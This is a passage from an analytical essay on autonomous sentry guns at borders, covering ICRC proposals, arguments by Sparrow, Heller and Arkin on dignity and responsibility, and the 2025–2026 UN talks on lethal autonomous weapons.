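A sentry gun that kept learning after an officer switched it on would almost certainly fail. The ICRC thinks that such weapons may be indiscriminate by nature, because the user cannot foresee how they will change. If the software learned from false alarms that figures crawling through the grass were usually deer, it might ignore a crawling soldier. After a raid, it might learn instead to treat crawling figures as attackers and fire at a wounded man.

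Image-recognition software that no longer learns is harder to judge. Engineers can measure how often it is wrong but may be unable to explain a particular mistake, and the error rate may change in unfamiliar surroundings, as the tests of pose recognition showed. "Sufficiently" explained could therefore mean anything from a known error rate to a reason for every shot. Unless a treaty defined the term, each army would decide what it meant for its own guns.

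The ICRC's proposed limits on other autonomous weapons would matter most for guns that shoot at drones. The ICRC wants to restrict automatic fire to things that are military "by nature", such as tanks and missiles. This would allow automatic fire at an attack drone but not at a farmer's camera drone that strays over a fence, and a small quadcopter may look the same whether it carries a camera or a grenade. Guns also could not fire automatically at a lorry carrying soldiers, since it may carry refugees the next day.

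A fixed gun easily meets a limit on area. A limit on duration is harder to meet, because a border gun is useful to an army for its ability to stay on all winter. Turning the gun on for short periods that an officer has to renew would serve the purpose of the limit better than turning it on once for months.

The most difficult condition is that no civilians be present. Read strictly, it would forbid an automatic anti-drone gun in Kyiv, where civilians live beneath its line of fire and also need its protection. Ukraine would be unlikely to accept that, and probably should not. A better rule for cities would limit the directions in which the gun can fire and require the army to weigh the danger from falling bullets against the damage the drone would do. An army guarding an empty stretch of border could meet the condition as the ICRC wrote it.

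The proposal leaves a gap in protection for tank crews, because automatic fire at a tank would remain lawful within the limits even though the crew may be trying to surrender. The ICRC accepts this risk because tanks are easier to tell from civilian objects and their status changes less. Someone approaching on foot would still have much stronger protection than someone in an armoured vehicle.

### Does automatic killing offend human dignity?

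The ICRC deliberately leaves the ethical arguments out of its position paper, including the argument that a machine should not decide who lives and who dies, however accurate it is.

Robert Sparrow examined this idea in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even enemies in war stand in a relationship to each other as people. On this view, a soldier who kills an enemy should at least acknowledge that the enemy is a human being and take responsibility for the attack. When a machine selects the victim, no human seems to have thought about that person at all.

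Sparrow found a weakness in the argument, which works best if the machine itself does the killing. If the machine is only a tool, like a rifle, the relationship is between the victim and the people who sent the machine, who may respect him as much or as little as an artillery crew does. He answered that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Customs for burying the dead differ, for instance, but treating a body in a way that one's own society finds degrading is still an insult. If people widely regard death by machine as degrading, that is a reason not to inflict it. He concluded that the foundations of the case against these weapons were weaker than critics had supposed, but strong enough to support a campaign for a ban.

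If the insult depends on convention, it might fade once armies had used automatic guns for 30 years and people had got used to them. Supporters of a ban can take this as a reason to act soon, while opponents can say that an objection was never very deep if familiarity would remove it.

A more practical reply is that most people value their safety more than being treated with respect. A defector would probably rather surrender to a machine that rarely misses a surrender than to a frightened soldier who often misses one. It is hard to justify putting him in more danger for the sake of his dignity.

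Even so, the dignity argument is stronger for people who are surrendering than for other killing. A man who raises his hands is asking for his life and offering obedience in return, and he needs a person to accept. Software might correctly hold fire, but if no human ever learns that he is there, nobody has answered him. This supports having a human operator more clearly than it supports the exact ban the ICRC proposes, though an operator who approves every prompt without looking treats the man no better than an automatic gun would.

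### Who answers for a wrongful shot?

In an earlier article, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. In his view, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose badly, or the commander, who cannot control what a sufficiently autonomous machine chooses. The machine itself cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use a weapon if nobody could fairly be held responsible for what it did.

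The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt gave the standard reply in 2013. He argued that somebody has to decide how to program the weapon and whether to use it, and that an officer who sends a machine to a place where he knows it will kill civilians is as guilty as if he had ordered soldiers to kill them. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group, also says that states and individuals remain accountable because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines.

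The East German cases show that courts can apply this to weapons that fire by themselves. Heinz Kessler and Fritz Streletz went to prison partly for deaths caused by mines, although neither had set one off. But East Germany's leaders had intended the border to kill people who crossed. A modern commander might believe that his gun would not fire on anyone who surrendered. If it then shot a man with his hands up, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone had meant to kill him, and war crimes usually require intent or knowledge.

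The responsibility gap is therefore real, but narrower than Sparrow suggested. The state would still be responsible for the wrongful killing, and a court could examine whether officers had ignored failed tests or chosen a reckless setting. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which nobody goes to prison. With a machine, however, responsibility for the mistake may be spread over a data supplier, a programmer, the general who approved the gun and the lieutenant who switched it on, and each can plausibly blame someone else.

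One named officer should be in charge of each gun whenever it is on, and the gun should record what its sensors detected and why the software selected a target. In September 2026, states cut a reference to traceability, the ability to reconstruct such events, from the United Nations text, which makes the promise of accountability less convincing.

### Mercy and patience

People who want a human to decide when to fire also argue that a soldier may take pity on an enemy he is allowed to kill. Kevin Jon Heller doubts this in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and feels no hatred, while real soldiers are tired, biased and afraid, and show little mercy in combat. He thinks machines will eventually follow the law of war better than people do.

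The history of border guards partly supports Heller. East German guards shot a man in the back as he climbed the Berlin Wall, and soldiers at the Gaza fence shot people who posed no apparent threat. But South Korean guards have repeatedly brought unarmed North Koreans across the line unhurt, which shows that an army can train people to approach a stranger before deciding what he is. Heller's evidence is about soldiers in combat, so it applies less to a guard who is behind a screen, in no danger and able to ask for help.

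Ronald Arkin points out that a machine doesn't have to protect itself. A sentry gun could therefore let a suspicious man come closer, warn him twice and hold fire until he attacked. This would protect many people whom a nervous guard might shoot, including those who freeze or misunderstand an order.

But a gun holds its fire only if it is programmed to. An army that regards its guns as expensive, or as the only defence on a stretch of border, may program them to protect themselves. Turkey made a related reservation in September 2026. According to the UN transcript, its delegate understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised, "including for self-protection". A gun that may automatically defend itself against anyone who comes near loses the advantage that Arkin describes.

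A remotely fired gun can wait as long as an autonomous one before firing, but a person decides when it fires. The main military disadvantage of the ICRC's proposed ban is that operators might not keep up with a mass attack. That disadvantage could be considerable for South Korea. It would be small at most other borders, where people arrive on foot, alone or in small groups, and the ban would remove a serious danger to defectors and refugees.

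### What the United Nations text contains

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's mine protocol was about to bind East Germany when Honecker announced the removal of the SM-70. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In 2023 they told the expert group to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and revised it repeatedly.

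The December 2025 draft prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons but does not ban targeting people as such, so enemy soldiers remain possible targets. The draft doesn't mention people who are hors de combat and protects them only indirectly, by requiring that any use comply with the law of war and by prohibiting weapons that cannot comply. A gun that could never spare a surrendering soldier would arguably be illegal under that prohibition, but its owner could reply that it complies wherever nobody is expected to surrender.

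The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says states should limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and make sure that someone can switch the weapon off in time. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects". A strict reader could take "military objects" as a limit on targeting people, because a soldier on foot isn't an object. But the draft says only that states "should" apply this restriction, and its stated purpose is to protect civilians.

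The chair's draft of the final report, circulated in July 2026, no longer included that restriction. The ICRC urged states to restore a stricter version and add the ban on targeting people. It warned that the weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, also lists a working paper from the Human Flag Association, which wants software to flag possible surrenders.

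The text became weaker in the final week. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said on 3 September that he had deleted a paragraph dealing with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations had objected that the word "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he thought that replacing it with "should" would have weakened existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

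The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for further cuts, which removed references to design, development and ethics. Brazil complained that the report also failed to recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. None of these accounts mentions a new ban on targeting people, and the report is very unlikely to contain one after so many cuts.

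The report requires control and human judgement, but an Italian delegate explained that people can exercise them "directly or indirectly". Turkey said that this did not mean constant, direct control in every phase. An army could therefore argue that an officer controls a sentry gun by choosing its zone and settings. Under that reading, nobody would have to look at the person before the gun fired.

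### Where four governments stand

South Korea supported the compromise. On 3 September its delegate was ready to accept the chair's text and urged others to ask only for critical changes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the following week South Korea wanted the talks to stay under the convention and include all major states. It neither demanded nor rejected a binding treaty in either statement. This position suits a country that plans to rely more on remote guns but faces an army that might not be bound by any treaty.

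Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate argued that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. A treaty that let states decide this would have very little to enforce, because a government could say that the person who switches on a gun controls it, and no other state could show that this was wrong.

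The United States also holds that existing law is enough, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. In September the US praised the expert group's work on human judgement but wanted several more years to study how the law applies and when armies must review modified weapons. It suggested more meetings each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges between governments.

Israel opposed the plan for binding rules in November, along with Russia and the United States, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. As far as is known, a soldier fires the guns in Israel's towers, and even the ICRC's ban would allow that, so this practice explains little of Israel's opposition. Israel may want to keep the option of automatic fire, or may object to the limits on other weapons.

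Support for a treaty grew quickly despite these governments. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. By November, around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press.

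### The decision of 21 November 2026

Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. The proposal failed. After talks that ran past their deadline, governments agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028.

People who followed the talks disagree about how much this achieved. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see it less positively. Campaigners quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* saw another two years of delay. The wording allows both views. United Nations bodies often use "elaborate" when they ask diplomats to draft a treaty rather than only discuss one. But governments did not commit to making the result binding, and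 the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

A nonbinding text could still help if armies wrote its standards into their manuals and buyers required manufacturers to meet them. But it would not give a defector any new legal protection.

The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as others did through the Ottawa process after failing to get a full ban on anti-personnel mines under the same convention. Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that develop and use these weapons. This is a serious objection for border guns, because Israel and the United States would probably stay out and South Korea might. But a treaty among other states could still deprive the makers of these guns of some customers and make automatic fire at people harder to justify, and waiting for Russia to agree may mean waiting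 indefinitely.

### Police and border guards in peacetime

The Geneva talks do not cover guns that police or border guards use in peacetime. The convention applies to armed conflict, and its members excluded riots and other internal disturbances when they extended it to civil wars in 2001. The December 2025 draft referred to international law in general when it called for human control, but states narrowed the final report to the law of war.

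A treaty like this would therefore cover some border guns but not others of the same model. It would apply to a gun on the front line in Ukraine but not to one that civilian guards put on the Mexican border. It could cover the turrets in Hebron, because the convention also applies to occupation, though the soldiers there mostly police civilians. Lawyers could argue about whether it would apply in Korea, where an armistice stopped the war in 1953 but no peace treaty followed.

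This leaves out law enforcement, where automatic fire is hardest to justify. The ICRC warns that if armies develop autonomous weapons for use against people, police and other security forces may acquire them too. It thinks such use would probably be incompatible with human-rights rules on force. Those rules already bind border guards, but they don't specifically ban automatic guns, so a court might not examine such a gun until it had killed somebody.

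A ban on developing the guns for war would reduce the danger indirectly, since there would be fewer to pass on. The Ottawa Convention is a more direct model, because its members may not use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, in war or peace. States could put the same wording in a treaty on autonomous weapons if they negotiated it outside the 1980 convention.
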